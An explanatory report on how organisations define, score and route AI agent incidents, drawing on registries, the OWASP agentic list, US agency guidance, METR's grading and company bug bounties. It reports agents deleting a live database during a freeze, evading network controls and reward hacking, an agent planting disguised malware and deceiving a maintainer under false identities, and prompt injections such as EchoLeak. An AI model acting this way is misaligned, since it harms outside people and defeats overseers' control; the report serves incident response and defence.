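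The registry is more useful for checking what a safety test leaves out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an attacker hides an instruction in the data a tool returns. The cases cover three of the registry's twelve kinds of system. Because they all involve an attacker, a company that relied on this benchmark would learn nothing about failures like Replit's. The registry lists 92 safety failures without an attacker, and 87 of them did real harm.

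The registry lacks much of the information an investigator would most want. The level of tool access is unknown in all 487 records, and in 390 the sources don't show whether a safeguard worked. The second reviewer could see the first curator's labels, so the researchers could not measure how often two people would independently agree. Their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

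More public reports would not fill most of these gaps, because the evidence is in private logs. Ezell and colleagues therefore designed their framework for investigators who can obtain such logs, though developers may keep them only briefly. The framework is adapted from methods used in aviation and other safety-critical fields to trace the chain of causes behind an accident, and it covers three kinds of cause.

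System factors are built into the agent: its training data and feedback, learning method, system prompt and scaffolding. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as a vague instruction, a tool with excessive access or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent handled its inputs. It may overlook or misunderstand information, choose badly, or carry out a sound choice wrongly. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe observable behaviour and don't claim that agents think as people do.

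They apply the framework to EchoLeak. The scaffolding's failure to filter the malicious email or block the outgoing data was a system factor, and the attacker's email in the inbox was a contextual factor. The cognitive error is uncertain. Copilot's model may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or it may have recognised the difference and complied anyway. These errors could need different fixes, and only detailed logs, including the model's written-out reasoning, could help determine which occurred.

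The categories sometimes overlap. For example, a badly chosen training reward is part of the system but also defines the task. Ezell and colleagues advise using whichever category helps to find a remedy. That is reasonable within one investigation, but it would make totals hard to compare across companies.

Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* is intended mainly for people who design agents or test them before launch. Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, started with failures it had found in Microsoft's agents, then consulted colleagues and outside developers. The taxonomy divides failures by effect into security failures, which damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the agent system, and safety failures, which harm users or society. It also separates failures found only in agents, such as faults in communication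 between them, from older ones, such as bias, that matter more once a system can act.

One case study follows an attacker who corrupts an agent's stored memory and uses it to extract data. Designers can learn from it that memory needs protection. Sorting incidents by effect is less helpful to a duty engineer, because a payment to the wrong customer might be a failure of integrity, a harm to a user, or both.

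Many security teams use a list from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. The list, called the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, appeared in December 2025. Kumar and colleagues wrote rules for deciding when each item applies to a record. The table gives shortened versions of these rules.

| OWASP item | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | An attacker's instructions or content redirect the agent |
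| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within its privileges |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Abuse of credentials, delegation or inherited privileges |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A hostile or compromised plugin, model, dataset or update |
| Unexpected code execution | Code runs where it should not have been able to |
| Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored information affects later decisions |
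| Insecure inter-agent communication | Somebody fakes, intercepts or alters a message between agents |
| Cascading failures | A fault spreads across agents, sessions or workflows |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A person relies on wrong or deceptive output and acts on it |
| Rogue agents | The agent behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its function or authority |

The ten items are a mix of causes and events, although Politano treats them all as causes. Memory poisoning is a cause, unexpected code execution is closer to an event, and a cascading failure describes how an event spreads. The $400 refund would qualify as a goal hijack and arguably as privilege abuse.

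The registry applies the OWASP list to 451 records, which carry 964 codes because 350 of the records have more than one. Counting each code as an incident would therefore more than double the total. Kumar and colleagues use the codes as a search index and warn against treating them as measures of risk. Their rule for "rogue agents" also includes agents that an adversary operates, so readers can't tell from the label whether anyone directed the agent.

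### The agencies' definition of a control incident

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, makes the question of who directed the action central. It defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed these to define the task scope or ensure human oversight.

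The definition covers the actions of agents, so a chatbot that encourages self-harm in an ordinary conversation falls outside it, no matter how serious the harm. "One or more" means a group of agents working together can cause a single incident. The agencies don't define "significant". They advise operators to set their own criteria and list severity scores as future work, so two companies could classify the same behaviour differently.

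An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. According to a footnote, actions count as instructed if they result from the agent obeying a prompt injection or from a backdoor (a hidden behaviour deliberately planted in the model). The agencies write that such actions are not "the primary cause" of a control incident. The word "primary" may mean that a case still counts as a control incident if the agent follows a hidden instruction and then goes further than the attacker asked.

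The definition works less well for agents that serve customers than for agents in training and evaluation, which seldom deal with customers. Suppose an honest customer asks a shop's agent for a refund after the return period has ended, and the agent pays. The customer is neither the operator nor, in the usual sense, an adversary, so under a literal reading of the definition the refund was uninstructed, even though the customer asked for it.

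Because the definition includes the words "explicit or implicit", it covers both of Anthropic's cases: the government form that the agent was told not to submit, and the false murder tip, which broke at most an implied limit. An operator therefore can't excuse the tip by saying it never told the agent not to send one. The agencies advise operators to give agents clear instructions about scope and restrictions, which leaves somewhat less room for argument about implied limits.

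The limits must also be "imposed by the operator". If a company orders its agent to copy a website against the owner's wishes, the owner may have a complaint, but no control incident has occurred. Human oversight appears separately from task scope because an agent can do its job correctly and still escape supervision. For example, a refund agent could pay the right amount but switch off the log of its tool calls.

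NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. An incident can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without instructions. EchoLeak is only a cybersecurity incident, because an attacker directed Copilot. The agencies also list control incidents that need not involve hacking, such as moving machinery without authority, contacting outsiders or making unauthorised payments.

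The two headings can overlap in law. The statutory definition includes violations of security policy, so an agent that exceeds its permissions inside its own company could qualify under both. Lawyers may have to deal with this overlap, since National Law Review expects the new terms to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation.

The agencies define a near-miss as an event that carries a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but doesn't become one, which is different from an incident that occurs but causes no harm. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge and internet access, with some safeguards switched off. Investigators found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source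 project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

The maintainer refused, and the investigators found no resulting harm in any of the runs, so a count based only on harm would leave this case out. But the agent had already deceived a real person outside its exercise, which fits the definition of a control incident. If a network filter had stopped the agent before it reached the maintainer, the attempt would probably have been a near-miss, which a count based only on harm would also leave out.

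### Who directed the action

The table divides incidents by who directed the action. Labelling an action "instructed" or "uninstructed" doesn't give enough detail to decide whom to call, because the instruction could have come from an employee, a thief or a careless engineer.

| Who directed it | Example | Likely owner | First question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | A user gets past weak identity checks and obtains a large refund | Fraud or abuse team | Was this user entitled to what they asked for? |
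| An attacker | EchoLeak: hidden instructions in an email make Copilot disclose data | Security team | Where did the instruction enter, and which other agents have read it? |
| The operator, by mistake | Matt Robb sets Meta's Muse to "Always", and it accepts an offer and sends out his address | Whoever configured the agent | What did the setting permit, and where else does it apply? |
| Nobody | Replit's coding agent deletes a live database during a change freeze | The agent's product team, with the model's developer | Which limit did the agent cross, and can others like it do the same now? |

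The refund in the first row is one of Politano's examples. The user requesting it is also an adversary, but uses the shop's request channel, so the remedy is a better identity check. An attacker who hides text in an email exploits the agent's failure to distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read.

The last two rows are harder to tell apart. Several laboratories blamed their agents' break-ins in 2026 on test environments that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. These still count as control incidents rather than operator mistakes, because the agencies' examples of control incidents include an agent's exploiting "a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error". A workable test is whether the operator's instructions or settings authorised the action itself. Robb's setting authorised Muse to answer buyers. The laboratories' open connections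 made the break-ins possible but did not authorise them, so nobody directed the break-ins and the open connections belong in the cause column.

Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* offers finer categories for cases that nobody directed. Cisco revised its AI taxonomy in September 2026 and added three kinds of "agentic autonomy failure". In excessive agency, an agent exceeds its authority, for example by skipping a required approval. In goal drift, it replaces or adds to its task. In reward hacking, it pursues the appearance of success, for example by gaming the measure used to judge its work.

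Cisco classifies the Replit deletion as excessive agency. It classifies the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents got around network controls during a security test, as both excessive agency and reward hacking. The second label applies because independent reviewers found that many of the agents had recognised the activity as out of scope but kept looking for ways to influence the program that scored them. People had set the objective, but the agents chose and coordinated the steps.

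Cisco's rules also separate an event from its impact. If engineers fully restore what an agent deleted, they may clear the outcome label, but the unauthorised deletion stays in the audit record. A shop that recovers its $400 should likewise keep the agent's payment on record, since the agent could make it again.

### Hijacked agents and outside victims

The agencies deliberately left hijacked agents out of their definition by counting injected instructions as instructions. A company that reported only control incidents would therefore omit EchoLeak and the $400 refund, although in both an agent did something its operator never wanted. Readers who used the company's count to judge how often agents go wrong would get too low a figure.

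According to the opinion piece in TechRadar, the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. NIST, NSA and CISA do state that a control incident "may or may not affect an external party", and they advise operators to contact those affected. But their definition of a control incident is of little use to a victim, because it depends on what the operator told the agent. If a company finds an agent on its server, its own logs are unlikely to show whether a criminal sent the agent or a laboratory lost control of it. The company therefore has to start with its ordinary procedure for break-ins.

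Operators may face a similar difficulty at first. An article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, argues that investigators usually don't know an agent's intent when an incident happens. (Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises the article in Arabic.) They do have an identity, its permissions and a log of actions, so the article recommends asking first whose credentials the agent used. BeyondTrust has an interest in that advice, but the question is a sensible place to start because staff can act on the answer before they understand the cause.

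According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA chiefly had in mind "pre-deployment" agents with reduced safeguards. The definition works best for these agents because the staff testing them usually wrote the instructions and control much of what the agents read, so they have a better chance of establishing that nobody directed an action. This is harder to establish for a shop's agent that reads emails from strangers all day, since any of those emails could contain instructions.

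There is still a good case for classifying incidents by cause. Eurasia Review argues that different causes may need different investigations even when the visible result is the same. If an attacker hid an instruction, the security team has to find it and check which other agents have read it. If there was no such instruction, that search would waste time while other agents running the same model might repeat the behaviour. Cisco adds that the defences differ. Filtering incoming text helps against hidden instructions but would not have stopped the Replit agent, which already had clear instructions not to change anything. Tests designed around attackers, such as InjecAgent, can also miss unprompted failures.

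The objections are strongest against using the distinction to decide whether an event deserves a response. NIST may eventually cover both kinds of event. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering two parts for its revised incident-response guide. One would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Hijacked agents would presumably belong in the first.

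Until then, an organisation can log every unauthorised action as an event straight away and record who directed it as "unknown". The shop's staff would record a $400 payment, halt the agent and revoke its access to refunds. They would change "unknown" to "attacker" once somebody found the hidden text in the email.

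## Scoring severity and setting escalation thresholds

The shop's staff can log a $400 payment before they know who directed it, but someone still has to decide whether it can wait until Monday. Severity is a rating of how serious an incident is. Escalation means passing the incident to people with more authority or expertise, and an escalation threshold is the point at which staff must do so. Some organisations rate the harm, some match the event to a class that comes with a deadline, and some work through a fixed series of questions. The same event can rank near the top under one method and near the bottom under another.

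### Rating the harm

The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* scores harm from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). Its scoring is based on CSET's harm categories, with measurable criteria added. Mylius (2025), who developed the tool, describes its ten categories in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. Five cover material harm: injury, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five cover toxic content, discrimination, privacy breaches, rights violations and harm to democracy.

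In the version Mylius describes, the tracker's language model first summarises the reports of an incident and identifies the harms. The model then scores those harms in a second request, which leaves out the original reports' commentary because it had led to errors. Early spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. MIT Risk Repository now says the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, though the supporting article has not yet been published. A one-point error hardly matters in a chart of 1,600 incidents, but in a company that calls its directors at level 4, it can determine whether they hear about an incident.

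One of the preset searches on the tracker's website sorts incidents by their highest score in any category. That is fine for browsing, but a company that used the same order to decide whom to help first would be assuming, for example, that a 3 for financial loss is as bad as a 3 for privacy infringement, which Mylius does not claim.

A bigger limitation for a duty engineer is that the scale measures harm that has already happened. This suits a database built from published reports, but during an incident the harm may still be developing, or nobody may know about it yet.

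METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades the 44 cases in its database on overreach (how far an agent knowingly went beyond its scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection), regardless of how much harm resulted. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would take to catch or stop the agent. At the bottom, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Higher up, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and at the top it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. An agent that conceals a harmless shortcut can therefore score higher than one that openly makes an expensive mistake.

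Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely, but no case involved an agent effectively disabling a monitor or erasing the logs. METR took 21 of the cases from documents that Anthropic publishes about its models, so the collection partly reflects how much each company discloses. The scale helps judge how hard agents are to control, but it can't be used to score a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm.

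Other scales are too coarse for everyday use because they group together incidents that need different responses. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees of lost control over AI. The mildest, "deviation", covers harm or inconvenience too small to meet the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. Almost everything that could go wrong at a shop would count as a deviation, so the label wouldn't help its staff decide what to do first.

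### Classes with deadlines

Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow*, part of a toolkit for governing agents, ties each level directly to a response time.

| Class | Definition | Respond within | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0, critical | The agent has harmed people or systems, or is doing so | 1 hour | Unauthorised payments, a leak of personal data |
| P1, high | The agent has bypassed a policy and could do harm if nobody intervenes | 4 hours | A successful prompt injection, a kill switch that fails |
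| P2, medium | The agent behaves oddly, with no confirmed harm | 24 hours | Unexpected tool calls, gaps in the audit log |
| P3, low | A setting is wrong, with no effect on users | 1 week | A badly configured rule, missing documentation |

Staff have 15 minutes to assign a class. A P0 means halting the agent and telling the lawyers within an hour, while a P3 goes on the list for the next round of engineering work.

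The examples don't specify how large a harm has to be. If the shop limits its agent to refunds of $25 and the agent pays $40, that is an unauthorised payment. On a literal reading it is a P0, as it would be if the agent had emptied the shop's bank account. But an agent that tries to plant malicious code in another organisation's software and fails has caused no confirmed harm, so the incident fits P1 better, which gives staff four hours instead of one.

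The shop could fix this by adding amounts to the examples. It would also need to reconsider rating a failed kill switch as only a P1, because stopping the agent is the first step in handling a P0. If the switch fails while the agent is emptying the account, four hours is too long to wait.

### A flowchart with gates

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a flowchart to decide whether an incident needs an international response. Each step works as a gate, since the answer can settle the outcome or send the incident on to the next step. The eight criteria are:

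1. AI causation: was AI a cause of the incident, and how confident are the assessors?
2. Scope: does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
3. Immediate escalation: did the system help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did a copy of the model itself leave its developer's systems without permission, or has the developer lost control of it?
4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assessors judge them as a group.
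5. Harm: what kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Spread: does containment need coordination between countries?
7. Irreversible damage: does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Near-miss: did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

Assessors escalate an incident if it meets the criterion for immediate escalation, or if it causes severe harm that spreads across borders. They issue an alert if it meets neither condition but other countries could use the information or need support. They discard everything else. An incident can meet the criterion for immediate escalation without having caused harm. Gomez and colleagues based this criterion on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any occurrence of smallpox, however few people are ill.

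They then applied the flowchart to ten incidents.

| Incident | Outcome | Notable detail |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Met the criterion for immediate escalation |
| Grok users create sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate | Severe only as a group |
| The agent platform Moltbook leaves a database exposed | Alert | Low actual harm, high potential harm |
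| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Severe only as a group |
| A coding agent publicly targets a maintainer who rejected its code | Alert | Operator and model unidentified |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
| Armed forces reportedly use AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to report a user's violent conversations | Discard | AI was not a cause of the later attack |
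| Russian-funded influence campaigns use generative AI | Escalate | Linked cases that crossed borders |
| A Russian-linked network seeds AI training data with propaganda | Escalate | Linked cases that crossed borders |

The flowchart worked best for serious events with a clear beginning and an identifiable link to AI, such as the espionage. Without the pattern criterion, it would have missed two of the five escalated cases. Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak, but any one image might score only 2 or 3. Harm to chatbot users also builds up across conversations that each look minor.

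The severity scale worked badly for both cases, even after the assessors had grouped the incidents. Each case scored 3 in several categories but 4 in none, and the scale has no rule for combining categories. Gomez and colleagues nevertheless report that both cases passed the severity gate, so the assessors seem to have used their judgment where the scale was inadequate. Gomez and colleagues explain that existing scales do not account well for distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. The MIT tracker's ten categories, for example, do not include psychological harm.

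One case discarded at the flowchart's opening question involved a user who later carried out a school shooting. OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's violent conversations, but the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. The flowchart discards the case because AI was a possible means of detecting the attacker, not a cause of the attack. That may be reasonable for a body that coordinates governments, but a company that used the same question would discard the kind of report its safety staff most need to escalate.

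The outcome for the coding agent is also debatable, because nobody has identified its operator or the model it used. An alert seems defensible, since the out-of-control criterion concerns the developer's control, which outsiders can't assess without knowing who the developer is. One could also argue from the same facts that the agent was out of control and needed immediate escalation.

Gomez and colleagues left intent out of the flowchart because assessors can rarely determine it at the start. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), by contrast, bases the response on the cause. It recommends graduated measures for adversarial losses of control and, for accidental ones, automated circuit breakers, which stop a system without waiting for a person. Staff often won't know which kind they face when a circuit breaker has to act, so it would probably have to stop the system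 in either case.

Ten incidents are too few to show how often the flowchart would fail, and its designers chose them. They acknowledge that other assessors might have answered some questions differently. A fixed order of questions does at least make errors easier to trace, because a reader can see which gate a case failed.

### The UK tests of July 2026

The attempted attack during the UK AI Security Institute's tests of seven models is particularly hard to place on a harm scale. The institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government. Its *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, which occurred in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was tested in 43 of the 122 runs and took 17 of the actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

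One Mythos 5 agent took the most serious actions. According to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes, it found a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and apparently mistook it for part of the exercise. The agent submitted malicious code disguised as a crash fix, emailed the project's maintainers under false names and created a second account to endorse its own work.

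SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the code contained malware. The agent then tried to hide what it had done and used the second account to discredit Demir. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's staff learned of this only after a security alert on 28 July about data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

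AISI found no resulting harm, although it says some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. At one point a suspicious outsider ran the code in an isolated environment that the agent could briefly access. A scale that counts only harm would give this event the lowest score, or perhaps none. That would accurately describe the damage, but the agent's attempt failed because other people were careful, and AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases. If the maintainer had accepted the code in a hurry, the score could have been far higher, even though the agent had behaved the same way up to that point.

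The test conditions limit what we can conclude about AI agents in general. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full capabilities. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to deceive people online. But AISI notes that agents acted this way in some runs even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

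Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but Eurasia Review rightly warns against reading this as a failure rate for commercial AI. It isn't a very good estimate of the rate under the test conditions either, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort.

AISI also can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Knowing this would help predict how the model would behave elsewhere, but it matters much less for the severity of this event, since the maintainer faced the same malicious code and false identities either way. The tests do show that an agent can try to deceive a real person over many steps without being instructed to.

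### Four events scored three ways

Suppose an organisation scores each event from 0 to 3 on five factors. This scheme and its scores are illustrative, not a published standard, and others could reasonably choose different numbers.

- Realised harm runs from none (0) to a death or a ruinous loss (3).
- Plausible harm is the worst harm that could reasonably follow, or could have followed, from this event. It uses the same steps.
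- Breach of authority is 0 if the system stayed within its permissions, 1 if it exceeded a limit within its task, 2 if it acted outside its task, and 3 if it also used deception or got around a control.
- Irreversibility is the difficulty of undoing the effects, including any that may still follow.
- Reach is 0 if the event affects nobody outside the organisation, 1 for one person, 2 for several people or another organisation, and 3 for thousands of people.

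The organisation has four events to rank. A chatbot sends a slur to one adult customer. Another chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, and nobody knows yet whether the teenager is safe. The shop's agent pays the $40 refund despite its $25 limit, and a supervisor later reverses the payment. The fourth event is the attempt to place malicious code in the GitHub project.

Staff can rank incidents by adding up the five scores or by taking the highest one. They can also apply two checks in order. If plausible harm scores 3, they call senior staff at once. If it scores lower but the system exceeded its authority, an engineer has a day to find out why. All other incidents go into a log for routine review.

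| | Slur to an adult | Self-harm, teenager | $40 refund | Malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realised harm | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Plausible harm | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Breach of authority | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Irreversibility | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Reach | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Result by sum | 4 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Result by highest factor | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Result by gates | Routine | At once | Within a day | At once |

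Scoring severity by realised harm alone would give the attempted attack the same score as a refund that the shop has already recovered. All three methods avoid that mistake, but they differ in other ways.

When the scores are added up, the malicious code ranks just above the conversation with the teenager, but rating the teenager's distress as 2 instead of 1 would produce a tie. More seriously, the scheme gives conversations no points for breach of authority, so they can never score more than 12 out of 15. If the teenager died, the event would score 10. If an agent mistakenly emailed 10,000 customers and showed each of them everyone else's address, the leak would score 1 for realised harm, 2 for plausible harm, 2 for authority, and 3 each for irreversibility and reach. Its total of 11 would rank it above the teenager's death.

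Changing the weights would help only partly. The *AI Security Severity Index (AISSI)*, from the security vendor PointGuard AI, adds five weighted metrics and gives 25% of the weight to harm that has occurred by the time of the report. Weights can correct a particular ranking, but several moderate scores can still add up to more than a single extreme score. A sum can also count the same fact twice. In the teenager's case, the possibility of death raises the scores for both plausible harm and irreversibility.

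If the organisation uses the highest factor score as the overall score, the teenager's death gets a 3 however low its other scores are. The email leak also gets a 3, because it reaches thousands of people and nobody can take back the addresses. This method tends to put many incidents at the top level. It works only if the factors are defined carefully enough that a 3 means roughly the same urgency on each. If staff gave the slur a 3 for irreversibility because nobody can unsay it, it would get the same overall score as the death.

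Singh's *Dominant-Harm-Anchored Severity Scoring Engine for AI Incident Classification* proposes a variation that starts from the worst harm and can lower the score if the evidence is weak. This could prevent a rumour from setting off a full emergency response, but evidence is usually weakest in the first hour, when underrating an incident can do the most harm. Singh partly addresses this by requiring human review of regulatory reporting decisions when confidence is low.

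Of the three methods, only the gates put the refund ahead of the slur. That is a sensible use of an engineer's time, because a limit that failed at $40 may also fail at $4,000. The gates also record a reason along with the level, so whoever takes the call knows whether to look for a person in danger or a broken control. Their weakness is that they miss events that fall just short of a gate. The email leak has a plausible harm of 2, so it would wait up to a day alongside the refund. The organisation could add a gate for events that reach thousands of people, but someone would have to anticipate the need before the leak happens.

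A sensible compromise is to use gates to decide who needs to know tonight, and a sum to order the cases that can wait. Both depend on good scores, which should account for who was affected. Gomez and colleagues point out that the same content can do very different harm depending on the reader, yet existing severity scales don't adjust for this. AI companies already try to predict users' ages and detect signs of mental illness, but don't use the results to rate incidents. In the example, plausible harm scored 3 partly because of the teenager's age.

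### Thresholds before the facts are in

When an incident begins, staff seldom know how much harm it has done. If they enter 0 for every unknown, the incidents they understand least will look the least serious. It is safer to start from the worst reasonable estimate and lower it as evidence comes in. However, high initial estimates also cause more escalations, and a manager who gets a call at night about every small refund will eventually stop answering.

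MeriTalk reports that participants at NIST's May workshop warned that agent failures could unfold faster than people can respond. Crossing some thresholds therefore needs to stop the agent automatically. The shop could set its payment system to block the agent after three refunds above the limit, and a person could decide later how serious the refunds were.

Thresholds also have to account for repetition. One slur can wait for routine review, but a hundred from the same model update should count as one larger incident. EU rules already require financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. The rules also set measurable limits, such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption. Gomez and colleagues recommend this approach over thresholds that only a lawyer could apply, or that are met only after mass casualties.

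Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that roughly half a million ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. Escalating every case would mean constant alerts, but senior staff would never hear about the problem if no case were escalated. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI company would similarly measure the usual rate of conversations showing these risk factors and escalate when it rises abnormally. The baseline is hard to choose because a company that starts measuring when the rate is already high could end up treating serious harm as normal.

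The US agencies leave most of these choices to each organisation. NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to establish "clear indicators, criteria, and severity scoring" for control incidents and near-misses. They suggest considering what the agent did and how far it affected internal or external systems, and note that some of their practices may apply only to more severe incidents. They have left a common score to future work. Until they produce one, two laboratories may rate the same incident differently, one at "level 3" and the other at "level 1". Companies could make their reports easier to compare by publishing the score for each factor as well as the overall level. Readers who disagreed with the weights could then recalculate the overall level.

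## Routing a report to the safety, abuse or security team

A report's severity level determines how quickly staff should act on it, but someone still has to decide which team gets it. A large AI company may have separate safety, abuse and security teams. The safety team works on the model's behaviour, mostly by retraining it or adjusting the filters around it. The abuse team deals with people who misuse the product, and can suspend their accounts. The security team protects systems and data. At a small company, one person or a supplier's help desk may do all three jobs.

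Some of the best public evidence on how companies divide this work comes from their bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws and reporting them privately. The bounty rules distinguish security problems from content problems. However, they only determine what a company will pay for, and a report that earns nothing can still be urgent.

### What three companies accept

Google launched a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. SecurityWeek reports that the top rewards go to what Google calls "rogue actions", attacks that change a victim's account or data. Someone who finds that hidden text in an email can make an assistant delete the recipient's files can claim a reward, but someone who talks the same assistant into writing something offensive cannot. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks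 (prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules) and alignment issues as out of scope. Many rogue actions would start with a prompt injection, so Google presumably means to exclude only injections that change what the model says and nothing else.

Google wants people to report harmful text through the product's feedback function. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that this captures the model version and the user's context, which the safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour. It adds that the lasting remedy is training across the whole model. This is a good reason to use the feedback function for one bad reply, but it seems less convincing for a researcher who has found a pattern across hundreds of conversations.

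Other organisations could borrow a distinction from Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which separate an abuse risk, inherent in the way a feature works, from a security vulnerability, a loophole that engineers can close. If the shop's refund form accepts unlimited claims, that is an abuse risk, because dishonest customers will exploit the form as designed, whereas showing one customer another's order is a security vulnerability. Under Google's 2025 programme, a single panel reviews both kinds of report and pays whichever reward is higher, so researchers lose nothing by choosing the wrong label. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, the move out of the older abuse programme also brought clearer rules on scope and reward amounts.

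The older of OpenAI's two public bounties covers security and excludes anything about the content of prompts and replies unless it has a further "directly verifiable security impact". Getting the model to insult you or write malicious code doesn't count. OpenAI explains that safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. People can report them through a separate form for feedback on model behaviour. OpenAI (2025) applies the same distinction when it assigns CVE numbers, which identify software flaws in a public catalogue. To qualify, a flaw must threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data, which rules out jailbreaks and hallucinations.

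Some dangerous agent behaviour doesn't meet that test, so in March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for issues that pose a real risk without being security vulnerabilities. It accepts:

- text from an attacker that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak data;
- an OpenAI agent doing something forbidden on OpenAI's own website at scale;
- other agent actions, if the harm is plausible and material;
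- leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information;
- ways of evading account bans and similar controls.

The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. A flaw that lets users reach data beyond their permissions still belongs in the security bounty, and staff can pass reports between the two programmes. Jailbreaks are out of scope here too. OpenAI may make an exception for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix.

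For hijacked agents, the rules also require that the attack work at least half the time. This excludes flukes and gives engineers something they can reproduce, but it would be too strict as a test of which attacks matter. An attack that works one time in ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and an attacker can easily send ten emails.

Microsoft grades prompt injections by their effect in its severity classification for AI systems. A prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the victim clicking on anything, and Important if the victim has to click. If the attacker can only influence the model's output, Microsoft calls it a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its principles for responsible AI. The only reason Microsoft gives is that severity depends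 on the security impact.

The current terms of Microsoft's Copilot bounty also exclude prompt injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker. Harmful text earns no reward, but people can report it through the same portal as security flaws by selecting "AI derived harm". This is probably the easiest arrangement for outsiders, who can use one portal and leave the sorting to Microsoft. However, anyone who finds a vulnerability in an OpenAI model has to report it to OpenAI, even if they found it in a Microsoft product.

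All three companies would treat a chatbot that encourages self-harm as a content problem. That sends the report to people who can change the model, but a feedback form is not suitable for an emergency. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 vendors and found that 36% provided no channel at all for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI.

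### NIST's plan for two kinds of guidance

The US government may soon offer organisations its own way of dividing reports. On 2 November 2026 NIST published Internal Report 8621, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). It covers a May workshop that drew more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia and elsewhere.

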